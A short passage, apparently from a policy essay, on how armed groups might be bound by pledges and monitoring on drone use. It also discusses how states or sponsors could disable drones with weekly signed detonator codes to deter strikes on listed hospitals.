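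Armed groups have also accepted outside monitoring of their weapons. Since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has invited them to sign a pledge against anti-personnel mines that includes compliance monitoring, and dozens have signed. A similar pledge on drones could include the hospital file, a ban on autonomous attacks against people and permission to examine a few drones. Groups that want international recognition have some reason to sign, but groups that bomb clinics on purpose do not. Of the checks described here, only an investigation after the strike could cover their drones.

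States have more influence over weapons that a group captures or receives from a sponsor. If the detonator needs a fresh signed code every week, a captured drone becomes useless within days unless somebody replaces the detonator. The army that lost the drone has its own reasons to want it disabled. A sponsor could use the same lock and withhold the next code after a strike on a listed hospital. But this would also show that the sponsor could have stopped the earlier strikes, and many sponsors prefer to deny having any control.
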